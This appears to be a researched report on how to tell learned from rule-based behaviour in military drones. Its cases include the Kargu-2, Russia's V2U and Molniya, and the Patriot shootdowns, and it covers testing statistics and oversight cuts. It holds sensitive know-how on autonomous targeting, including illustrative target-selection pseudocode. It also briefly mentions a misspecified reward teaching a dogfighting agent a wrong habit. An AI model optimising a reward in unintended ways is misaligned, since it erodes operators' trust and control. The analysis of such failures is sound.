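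Misdescribing a product is riskier in a contract, because a supplier that knowingly bills the American government for something it didn't deliver can face a fraud case. Contracts can also reveal a method indirectly. An order for 50,000 labeled pictures of vehicles would be good evidence that someone planned to train an image classifier. But a contract records what the customer wanted, and the finished product may be different.

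A technical paper can establish whether one version of a system used scripted, rule-based or learned behavior. Lockheed Martin's engineers published the reward formulas and network structure of their AlphaDogfight agent, which show that it learned to fly. A test report shows how well a specific version worked, but neither kind of document shows what software a weapon carried in combat a year later.

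Recovered hardware ranks higher than documents because it comes from a weapon that somebody used, and the maker could not choose what outsiders would see. This ranking is only a rough guide. A detailed paper is better evidence of whether a weapon's behavior was learned than a circuit board with a burned memory chip.

Even with intact software, an analyst may need the training records to tell whether a system's behavior was learned or written by hand. A decision tree distilled from a trained model can look like hand-written rules. The records would also show which images or simulated flights the model was trained on, which helps an analyst predict where it will fail.

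### Reading a Navy announcement

In August 2025 the U.S. Navy tested new software on the BQM-177A, an uncrewed jet that imitates an anti-ship cruise missile for target practice. *Navy demonstrates AI autonomy on BQM-177A target*, the announcement from the Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), calls the test a demonstration of "artificial intelligence-based autonomy", but the details are much more modest.

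Shield AI flew two of the jets on August 5 at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. One demonstrated Advanced Vehicle Control Laws (AVCL), software that turns high-level mission commands into flight control inputs. The other had "additional autonomous behaviors", which the Navy did not specify.

AVCL does roughly the job of flight autonomy on a Collaborative Combat Aircraft. A very simple control law for turning to a new heading would be

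bank angle = k × (desired heading − current heading)

If the jet is heading 250 degrees, the commanded heading is 270 and k is 1.5, the jet banks 30 degrees, or 1.5 times the 20-degree difference, and levels out as the difference shrinks. An engineer can choose k by hand. Engineers could also train a network to do this job, but nothing in the Navy's description suggests that they did.

The jet that demonstrated only AVCL is therefore not evidence of machine learning, and "artificial intelligence" probably refers to something on the other jet. The Navy had contracted Shield AI in August 2024 to integrate its Hivemind software with the BQM-177A, so the additional behaviors very likely came from Hivemind. Greg Crewse, the Navy's program manager for aerial targets, summarized the test better than the headline did when he said the team had demonstrated AVCL "while adding some autonomy elements".

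The announcement shows that both jets flew, that the control laws worked well enough to satisfy the Navy, and that one jet carried additional software. It doesn't show that any function was learned, or even rule out a script, because an "autonomous behavior" could be a weave that starts 40 seconds into the run regardless of what the ship below is doing. The Navy says Hivemind uses live sensor data to make decisions and plan routes, but this describes the product in general, not what it did on August 5.

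A little more information would have narrowed this down. If the Navy had reported that the jet changed course when a ship switched on its radar, readers could have ruled out a script, provided the timing was not prearranged. If it had said that the jet used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, readers could have checked that claim against the contract or a test report.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

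The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter from STM that dives onto its target and explodes. It became famous because of two sentences by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country. The panel wrote that, during a 2020 offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that their programming let them attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

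Because of the "or", we can't tell which weapon carried out any particular attack. The second sentence describes what the systems could do without a radio link, but a drone with that ability may still have had an operator watching. Neither sentence mentions learning.

The panel also gave little support for the claim. The sentence about data connectivity has no footnote, although the next one, about jamming, cites a confidential source. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic. Theatrum Belli, a French military affairs site, pointed out that the panel had gathered most of its evidence remotely because of the war and the pandemic. Without intercepts of the drones' radio traffic, it is hard to see how anyone could have known they were flying autonomously.

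The panel's report also lists an Israeli Harpy among the weapons that had reached the same side in the war. The Harpy can find and attack a radar without an operator's link or a trained model. The panel's account of the offensive doesn't mention the Harpy, but a "fire, forget and find" weapon in Libya could have been entirely rule-based, which further weakens the link to machine learning.

The panel wrote that people had programmed the drones to attack, but many news reports went further. EurAsian Times (2021) reproduces a Business Insider headline with nearly the opposite claim, that a "rogue killer drone" hunted down a person "without being instructed to". KPBS (2021) was more careful and reported that the Kargu-2 "purports to use" machine learning.

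The campaign group Stop Killer Robots changed the meaning of the panel's sentence by shortening it. Its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* replaces the mention of uncrewed combat aircraft with an ellipsis, which leaves autonomous weapons as the only attackers in the quotation.

Specialists disagreed about how much to infer from the panel's report. Petra Rešlová's case study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints an article from The Verge that quotes two of them. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the attack used machine learning. Jack McDonald of King's College London said that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but "we don't necessarily know if it was" doing so. He also noted that the fighting had involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties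 to one weapon. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

STM denied that the drone attacks by itself. According to EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, said an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike. He said the company used autonomous technology only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart.

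This denies autonomy in the attack but comes close to confirming a learned function. Telling people from animals in live video is a typical use of a trained image network, and STM advertises "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform". In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official Ismail Demir also denied an autonomous attack but said Turkey had the technology to field this capability. He added that a human also controls the flight to the target, which is hard to reconcile with Guleryuz's statement about navigation.

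The Kargu-2 therefore probably has learned target recognition, but no one has shown that it chose and attacked a target by itself in Libya. Footage would not help, Kallenborn explained, because a Kargu-2 in autonomous use "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Radio recordings or the log of a recovered drone might have shown whether it did, but the panel cited neither.

### What the V2U's parts can and can't prove

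Ukraine has far more physical evidence about Russian drones, because many of them crash without exploding. In June 2025, its military intelligence agency disclosed the components of the V2U. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) lists a Chinese Leetop A203 minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run neural networks for processing images. The agency said the drone's key feature was its ability to find and select targets by itself.

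Other parts complicate that claim. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the drone also had a router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile provider. An operator could use this to fly it by live video over the local phone network. Yet the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reports that, according to CSIS, analysis of V2Us suggested that they lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. Both could be right if Russia built more than one version. Where there is a router, the wreck can't show whether anyone was using it when the drone attacked.

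The evidence on navigation is also indirect. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* reports that the V2U had only one GPS module, which the Ukrainian agency took as a sign that Russia had stopped relying on satellite navigation because of jamming. The agency suggested that the drone compares its camera view with stored pictures of the ground. Analysts at RUSI, a British defense institute, said in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* that a drone with a laser rangefinder could instead measure how the ground rises and falls and match this to a stored map. Cruise missiles did much the same with radar altimeters decades ago, without a trained model.

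Euromaidan Press adds that the V2U looks for targets that match "pre-loaded images" of tanks, rocket launchers and other valuable equipment. This could describe two very different methods. In template matching, which is hand-written, the computer slides a stored picture T across the camera image I and calculates

error(x, y) = Σ (I(x + u, y + v) − T(u, v))²

where x and y give the position being tested, and the sum runs over every pixel (u, v) of the stored picture. The position with the smallest error is the best match. The method works well when the target looks almost exactly like the picture, but it can fail if the drone sees the tank from another angle.

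A trained network handles new angles much better than template matching does, and the drone stores only the network's parameters, not the pictures it was trained on. A folder of tank photographs in the drone's memory would therefore suggest template matching, while a file of several million numbers would suggest a network.

A powerful processor is weak evidence that a system uses learned rather than hand-written software, because hand-written image matching can also require a lot of computation. For example, a template 20 pixels square has about 286,000 possible positions in a camera image of 640 by 480 pixels. Checking all of them takes about 115 million squared differences per image, or 3.4 billion a second at 30 images a second, although engineers know ways to reduce this.

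The processor also can't show whether a human was in control. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) describes a drone with the same Nvidia module and a radio modem that let operators fly it manually from up to 150 kilometers away. Calibre Defence notes that Helsing and the American drone maker Skydio also use Jetson computers. The module does make learned vision more likely, since a drone that only followed waypoints would not need one.

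### The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia

A more complete case followed in 2026. On July 6 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarize an investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian officials and specialists who had examined the wreckage. Their findings carry different weight for autonomy and for learning:

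| Finding | Evidence of autonomy | Evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Strong | None |
| A camera and a Jetson Orin | Weak | Moderate |
| Stored images of the terrain | Moderate, since the drone could hold its course without help | Weak, since template matching could use them |
| Code that showed which kinds of targets the drone had trained to recognize | Moderate | Strong |

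The missing antenna is stronger evidence of autonomy than the processor is. An operator could still control a drone without a radio through a fiber-optic cable, as happens with some drones in this war, but investigators would probably have noticed the cable's spool.

The code is the strongest evidence about learning, and the Ukrainians could read it only because the module was not encrypted. Meduza explains that an operator apparently sent the drone to the gas station, where it picked out something like a propane tank. An invented program of this kind would fit the account:

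```
detections = network(camera_image)
tanks = detections labeled "propane tank" with confidence above 0.6
if any tanks:  steer toward the one with the highest confidence
else:          continue along the programmed course
```

Only the first line uses a trained model. The decision to attack the tank with the highest confidence score is an ordinary rule, so the drone would be a hybrid system. Either part could cause its most serious mistakes. The network might label a water tank as propane, or the rule might send the drone toward a real propane tank with people beside it.

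Whether the drone was "fully autonomous" depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the gas station, a human selected it and the drone selected only where to hit it. Under the Pentagon's definitions, that could make the weapon semi-autonomous. If the target was the propane tank, the drone selected it without a human and was autonomous. The code could help answer this by showing whether the drone would attack a propane tank it passed on the way to the station.

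The public evidence still has gaps. The reporters saw and photographed Nvidia modules in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. The description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Still, learned target recognition is much better supported here than in Libya, because someone has reportedly examined the software.

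### Ukrainian drones that finish an attack alone

Ukraine uses a narrower function called terminal guidance. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone steers itself through the last part of the attack, when jamming is most likely to cut the radio link. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, Kateryna Bondar describes the usual hardware as an add-on module with a chip, sometimes with its own camera, that fits almost any drone. The chip analyzes the video on board, so the pilot sees images that software has already interpreted.

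Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* describes drones that can lose contact with their pilots and still hit the targets they were pointed at. One is the Bumblebee, from a venture backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Ukrainian startup NORDA Dynamics sells modules that give cheap drones the same ability.

Locking on to a target that the pilot has selected doesn't require learning. The drone could save the selected patch of pixels, use it as a template to find the target in the next image, and update it as the target appears larger. Television-guided missiles were already tracking targets by their visual contrast in the 1970s. A module that labels an object as a tank before the pilot selects anything is better evidence of a trained network, because it has to recognize a kind of object and not just follow a patch.

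Russian teardowns of a Ukrainian drone, the Hornet, produced evidence about how it is controlled. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that Russian photographs show antennas in the drone's wings, and that a Russian blogger said the control signal is hidden among civilian Wi-Fi traffic. The antennas make it likely that a pilot can control the drone for at least part of the flight, but they can't show whether the pilot or the software was steering at impact.

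### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

In July 2026 CSIS judged that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on the drone itself. The paper's next sentence calls Russia's V2U "fully autonomous". CSIS's demanding standard for true autonomy may explain the apparent contradiction. To meet that standard, a drone given a goal by a person must plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it.

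The evidence from Zaporizhzhia became public in August, after that judgment, but doesn't clearly overturn it. The Molniya could apparently navigate by stored images and recognize a target. But people had programmed its course and picked the gas station, and there is no sign that it chose among ways to attack. It therefore doesn't meet the CSIS standard, even if it meets the Pentagon's much simpler definition of an autonomous weapon.

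According to Meduza, Ukraine said Russia had been testing autonomous AI drones around Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, said Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Earlier, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* had described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions to attack. That description no longer fits what Ukraine is testing, though it may still fit most of what Ukrainian units use every day.

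### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Vendors have a reason to exaggerate, since "AI" helps sell weapons and may worry an enemy. The Russian drone maker Kronshtadt is a well-documented example. In 2021 it presented its large Orion drone as progressing in stages toward autonomy, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found many commercial American components but none of the advanced onboard computing that AI processing usually requires. Bondar concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automated assistance.

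The missing computer is good evidence against a large image network on the aircraft, but it doesn't rule out all learned software. A network with 113 parameters would run on almost any chip. Kronshtadt also said that much of its AI was in the operator's workstation on the ground, which nobody can examine by taking apart the aircraft. The company seems to know something about machine learning, since it sells Mushtra-E, a system for retraining the image networks that drones use.

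American regulators have punished similar exaggeration outside the arms trade. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. Military customers can demand the same kind of records as regulators, but the public rarely learns what those customers find.

Governments and vendors also have reasons to understate a capability. STM's statements show pressure both to promote autonomy and to understate it. The company advertised machine learning and autonomous flight to buyers, then stressed the operator's button when the UN panel's report brought criticism. In the United States, a weapon that counts as semi-autonomous can avoid senior review, so a program office has a reason to understate autonomy. The directive's extra duties for AI give it a weaker reason to understate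 learning. Understatement is harder to document than exaggeration because exposing it usually requires access to the software.

Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that the Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects, but a spokeswoman would not say whether it was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. The department's own records were not fully reliable. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that the department improve how it compiles its inventory of AI activities.

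The people who examine the wreckage also have interests. Ukraine wants tighter controls on the Western chips in Russian weapons, and Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the Nvidia computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Ukrainian officials therefore gain from emphasizing both the chip and the danger of the software it runs. Their findings may still be true, but this interest makes the details that weaken their case especially credible. For example, when Ukrainian intelligence introduced the V2U as a drone that selects its own targets, it also disclosed the mobile router that could let a human fly it.

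## Does learned behavior carry different risks?

Learned behavior can fail in ways that are harder to anticipate than the failures of hand-written rules, but rules can also cause accidental deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the U.S. Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft after its software, which applied programmed criteria, classified them as missiles. The bigger difference is in testing, because an engineer can often find a bad rule by reading it but has to run a trained network to find most of its faults, sometimes far more often than is practical for a military.

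### How each kind fails

A script fails when the situation departs from the plan, so scripts suit tasks in which little can change. A drone scripted to bank right twenty seconds into its flight will do so even if a headwind has slowed it and there is now a hill on its right. Anyone who knows the script and the terrain can foresee the crash.

Rules can handle more situations than a script can, but only those their authors thought of. The patrolling drone's turn rules were written for a single intruder. If two approach from opposite sides, the sensor may report first one and then the other, and the drone will turn back and forth between them. A threshold can also be wrong. Under its rules, the drone ignores anything more than 5 kilometers away. That leaves plenty of time to meet a light aircraft, but a jet closing at 600 meters per second covers the distance in about eight seconds, roughly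 as long as the drone needs to turn 90 degrees.

Some of the hardest faults to find come from combining rules that each make sense alone. Suppose one rule sends a drone home when fuel is low and another turns it around at the edge of a no-fly zone. If the zone lies between the drone and its base, the drone may go back and forth at the edge until it runs out of fuel.

The typical faults of a learned model start with its training. A network trained on pictures of tanks in summer fields may miss a tank under snow, an example of distribution shift. A badly specified reward can teach the wrong habit effectively, as one seems to have taught Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent to break off its attacks at 800 feet. An enemy can also design a pattern that the network mistakes for something else. Retraining can disturb what already worked. Adding ten thousand pictures of snow-covered tanks may improve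 recognition in winter but worsen it in summer, and a reviewer could not tell this by comparing the old and new parameters.

Rule-based systems have similar problems. A flare can divert a missile that homes on the hottest point, and rules written for one war may be badly wrong for the next.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Patriot's software had labeled the jet an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar. The criteria for that label covered flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to a friend-or-foe signal. The Tornado met all of them. It probably failed to reply because a power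 failure had disabled its transponder without any warning to the crew.

The criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the inquiry found them "very broad". It concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In the terms used for the drone, the threshold was bad and the rules could not properly handle a friendly jet with a transponder that wasn't working.

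The criteria were only one of eight contributing factors. The battery could not run a second kind of friend-or-foe check because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

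The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, but the term refers to the battery working without its normal links to headquarters, and people decided to fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed this incident and a second one, in which the Patriot system mistook a friendly aircraft for a ballistic missile. Three people died in the two shootdowns. CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute, identifies the second aircraft as a Navy F-18 and attributes both shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

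The board described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", a design that would suit a heavy missile attack. But the war's first 30 days brought only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The rules were operating in conditions very different from those they were designed for, much like a neural network after a distribution shift.

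Such a lopsided ratio makes false alarms a serious problem for any classifier. Suppose the software correctly labels all nine missiles but mislabels one friendly sortie in a thousand. It would be right 99.9 percent of the time, yet 41 of its 50 alarms would be false. The result would be the same whether engineers wrote the criteria or trained a network.

### Two failures of learned recognition

A U.S. Air Force experiment shows how learned behavior can fail. In December 2021, Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described a target recognition program that had performed well at first. It had learned from images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

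The program's output gave no warning that conditions had changed. A network calculates its confidence with the same parameters that produce its answer, so the score can be least reliable in changed conditions, when operators most need it. The Patriot software gave no warning either, but the inquiry could name the criteria at fault and recommend tighter ones. To fix the recognition program, engineers would have to collect more suitable images, retrain it and test it again.

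Nobody was hurt in that experiment, and the closest fatal case is civilian. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software switched its label for her several times, between options such as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Uber's self-driving group used trained networks to detect road users, so this labeling was very probably learned.

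Other design choices made the unstable labels fatal. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict where she was going. Uber's design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, the kind of omission found in rule-based systems. The board's main finding was that the operator, distracted by a phone, had failed to watch the road. In Kuwait, too, a person who was supposed to catch the machine's mistake did not.

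### What testers can do with each kind

A tester can check a script by reading the plan and running it a few times. Rules and networks allow different kinds of evidence:

| Method | Hand-written rules | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Read the conditions and look for missing cases | Examine the training data and the reward, since single parameters explain little |
| Formal proof | Often practical for a precise requirement | Practical for small networks and narrow requirements |
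| Coverage testing | Run every branch at least once | Spread the tests over the range of situations |
| Statistical testing | Count failures in realistic trials | Count failures in realistic trials |

A formal proof shows that software meets a requirement for every possible input. Some proofs are easy for both rule-based and learned behavior. The drone's rules can command only 45 degrees left, 45 degrees right or level flight, so they can never exceed 45 degrees. The drone's 113-parameter network has the same limit, because its last step multiplies 45 degrees by a number between −1 and 1.

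Proving that the network always turns toward the intruder is much harder than proving it for the rules, where a reviewer only has to check two lines. A program has to show that no combination of bearing, range and the other three observations makes the network turn the wrong way. Such programs exist, but their running time can grow very steeply with the size of the network.

A proof also covers only the written requirement. Even if engineers had proved that the Patriot software applied its criteria perfectly, the Tornado would still have met those criteria.

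The usefulness of coverage testing depends even more on how engineers built the software. Four well-chosen tests can run all four branches of the drone's turn rules. Larger programs have far more combinations, and ten settings with three options each can combine in 59,049 ways. But a neural network performs the same multiplications for every input, so a single test runs every line of its code and reveals almost nothing about its faults.

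DoD (2024), the Pentagon's manual for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, suggests measuring how closely the test data match real operations and how much they differ from the training data. It also mentions differential testing, in which testers give the same inputs to similar programs and investigate any disagreement. This method would suit a retrained network well, because testers could compare it with the previous version and concentrate on situations where the two respond differently.

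### What 21 clean flights can show

If p is the failure rate per flight and n is the number of independent flights, testers can calculate the rate that would leave only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 percent upper limit. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time.

| Flights without a failure | Upper limit on failures per flight |
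|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The X-62A made 21 test flights with learned agents. If one unchanged system flew 21 times without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 13 percent, which an air force would not accept for routine flying.

Breaking Defense reported that the X-62A's software did change, sometimes within a day. If engineers had made the last change just before the final five flights, only those five would directly test the final version, and the limit would rise to 45 percent. If they had changed it before every flight, each version would have one clean flight and a limit of 95 percent, which rules out almost nothing.

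The whole record would still limit the average failure rate. For 21 versions with different rates, the chance of no failures is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₁) ≤ (1 − p̄)²¹

where p̄ is the average of the 21 rates. A clean record therefore makes an average above 13 percent unlikely. But a military fields a particular version, not an average. Twenty perfect versions followed by one that fails on half its flights would have a clean record half the time.

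After a small edit to a rule, engineers can often repeat only the tests that the edit affects and reuse the other results. Earlier results are a weaker guide after a learned policy is retrained. Engineers could still use earlier test results for a hand-written safety monitor that checks the policy, as long as the monitor itself hasn't changed.

It's also unclear whether all 21 flights belong in the calculation. The clean record Kohler reported covers only the dogfights, which were one part of the test program. Flights may also vary in how many maneuvers they include, so they are not equally good tests.

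Testers would need about 3,000 failure-free flights of the same version to show that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. Developers can run that many in a simulator, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator is faithful to the real aircraft.

### Testing guidance and the staff to apply it

The Pentagon's manual contains several sensible checks for learned systems. Testers should keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike those in training. Simpson's recognition program needed this check. Testers should also seek contract terms that give them the training data, the model's parameters and details of the training method. Their plans must record when and how often developers train the model, including any training during a test.

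The manual calls for both a model's accuracy and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. In the example with 41,000 sorties, accuracy would be 99.9 percent but precision only 18 percent.

As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the procedures for testing them are not mature. It covers a drone's trained image recognition but not a policy that learned to dogfight by trial and error. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still requires realistic testing of any weapon it covers, but the manual gives testers of such a policy no detailed method.

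DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests that engineers run while a system is in development. The department published a companion for autonomous systems, DoD (2025), later that year.

The office that wrote the manual lost most of its civilian posts less than six months later. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Accounts of its earlier size vary. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled.

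The testing office has since regained some of its civilian posts. The posts that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists by area in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 before the order, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. Air warfare posts fell from 14 to 4, then rose to 6. Meanwhile, the number of programs the testing office oversaw fell from 265 to 173, partly because the Pentagon had canceled or merged some of them. There were two or three programs for each civilian post before the cut and nearly six just after it.

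Hegseth said the office had redundant functions and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety, and the armed services still conduct the tests themselves. GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes. But staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. The loss of independent staff may matter especially for learned systems, because a hidden set of test data is useful only if someone other than the developer has the time and skill to maintain it.

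Members of Congress objected in a letter that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts affected testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The Pentagon is trying to adopt AI faster. Its January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. The strategy also directed the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) welcome the removal of old barriers but argue that the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. The June 2026 presidential memorandum made assurance a priority but did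 not name an office to provide it or direct money to the work.

GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February. The office overseeing responsible use had then filled only three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that some projects with AI capabilities, including weapons, do not closely follow those guidelines.

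Older problems with weapons testing remain too. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies, and the department fully agreed with seven. The August letter from members of Congress said the department had addressed none of them.

### Does the method matter more than the mission?

Some engineers and officials treat learning as a separate risk because it is hard to predict or explain what a trained model will do. The Pentagon's manual warns that AI models often depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. The certification problem that Valpiani raised after the X-62A dogfights reflects the same concern.

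Steve Fendley of Kratos, which makes the Valkyrie drone, takes a similar position in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force*. He said that military users need to trust a drone completely to do what they expect, so Kratos has "drawn a box around deterministic approaches to AI". This rules out true swarming, in which the machines decide among themselves what each will do, but still allows learned behavior, since a frozen network can be deterministic. A swarm that follows simple hand-written rules can surprise its designers, so unpredictability is not unique to learned systems.

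The opposing view is that a weapon's function, its targets, how long it operates and how much control people keep matter more than its method. The definitions in American policy mostly follow this view. Inside Unmanned Systems points out that some Cold War missiles and torpedoes could already classify targets and drew no protests, probably because civilians don't own tanks or warships. The risk of error grows when a weapon searches for people on foot or vehicles that could be civilian.

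A short calculation supports this view. If a weapon has a probability q of wrongly attacking each harmless object it meets, and it meets m of them, the probability of at least one wrongful attack is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

| Search | Error rate q | Harmless objects met | Chance of a wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, over open sea | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| All day, over a town | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
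| All day, over a town, with a better classifier | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a poor classifier on a short mission can be safer than a much better one on a long mission. A human who caught nine of every ten mistakes would reduce the risk over the town as much as the better classifier does.

Human control has that value only if the person has the time and information to disagree. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and had learned to trust the machine. Kane and Chaudhry report that during the 2026 campaign against Iran, U.S. Central Command used the language model Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds. Many people can share the checking, but Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may lead operators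 to defer too readily.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It also called for limits on what other autonomous weapons may target, and on where and how long they may operate.

The mission largely determines how many chances a weapon has to make a mistake and how much harm each mistake does. The method affects how confident anyone can be about q. Testers measure q under particular conditions, and a new camera angle made Simpson's recognition program wrong about three times in four. Rules can fail just as suddenly, but a reviewer is more likely to find the reason before the weapon is used. Learning is therefore a good reason to demand more testing and stricter limits on a mission, but the Patriot incidents show that those limits shouldn't be relaxed just because a weapon's behavior isn't learned.

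### When rivals believe each other's claims

Inflated claims about learning carry a risk even if the software is never deployed. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior American defense officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. An exaggerated announcement abroad could therefore help start a real program in the United States.

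A government can respond to a claim that it thinks is probably false. Suppose it would cost C to prepare for a rival's new drone and L to face that drone unprepared. If p is the probability that the claim is true, preparation is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If being unprepared is 20 times as bad as preparing, a planner should prepare whenever the claim has more than a 5 percent chance of being true. Even a planner who is 90 percent sure that the claim is empty should therefore prepare. The rival will see the new weapons but not the planner's doubts, and may then build more of its own.

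Similarly, at a Soviet air show in 1955, bombers reportedly flew past more than once to make the fleet look larger. American intelligence overestimated Soviet production, and the United States built more bombers in response. Photographs from U-2 spy planes later showed that the Soviets had no lead.

After an exaggerated claim is exposed, as wreckage did for Russia's Orion drone, an air force might dismiss a later claim that is true. A software update could give a familiar aircraft new abilities without changing how it looks.

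Rivals can misjudge intent as well as capability. Inside Unmanned Systems notes that some of the American wingmen may be unarmed but an enemy won't be able to tell which. If one suddenly turned toward a border, the other side would have to guess whether a person had ordered the turn or the software had made a mistake. A government that had advertised tight human control would struggle to convince anyone that the turn was an accident. If it had advertised full autonomy, its rival might doubt that anyone could call the aircraft back.

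Autonomy can make this worse by leaving less time to ask. In a wargame that the research organization RAND described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. That danger does not depend on learning, because a hand-written rule can trigger an attack as quickly as a neural network can.

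## Would arms control rules depend on the difference, and could inspectors check it?

Most proposed rules for autonomous weapons would apply equally to hand-written and learned software, because they concern what a weapon does without a person. A few proposals single out learning, usually learning that continues while the weapon is in use. These would be much harder to verify, because an inspector would need to know how a weapon's software was developed to confirm that it did not learn how to choose its targets. Confirming that a person approved an attack requires a reliable record of the approval.

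### What the Geneva text says about learning

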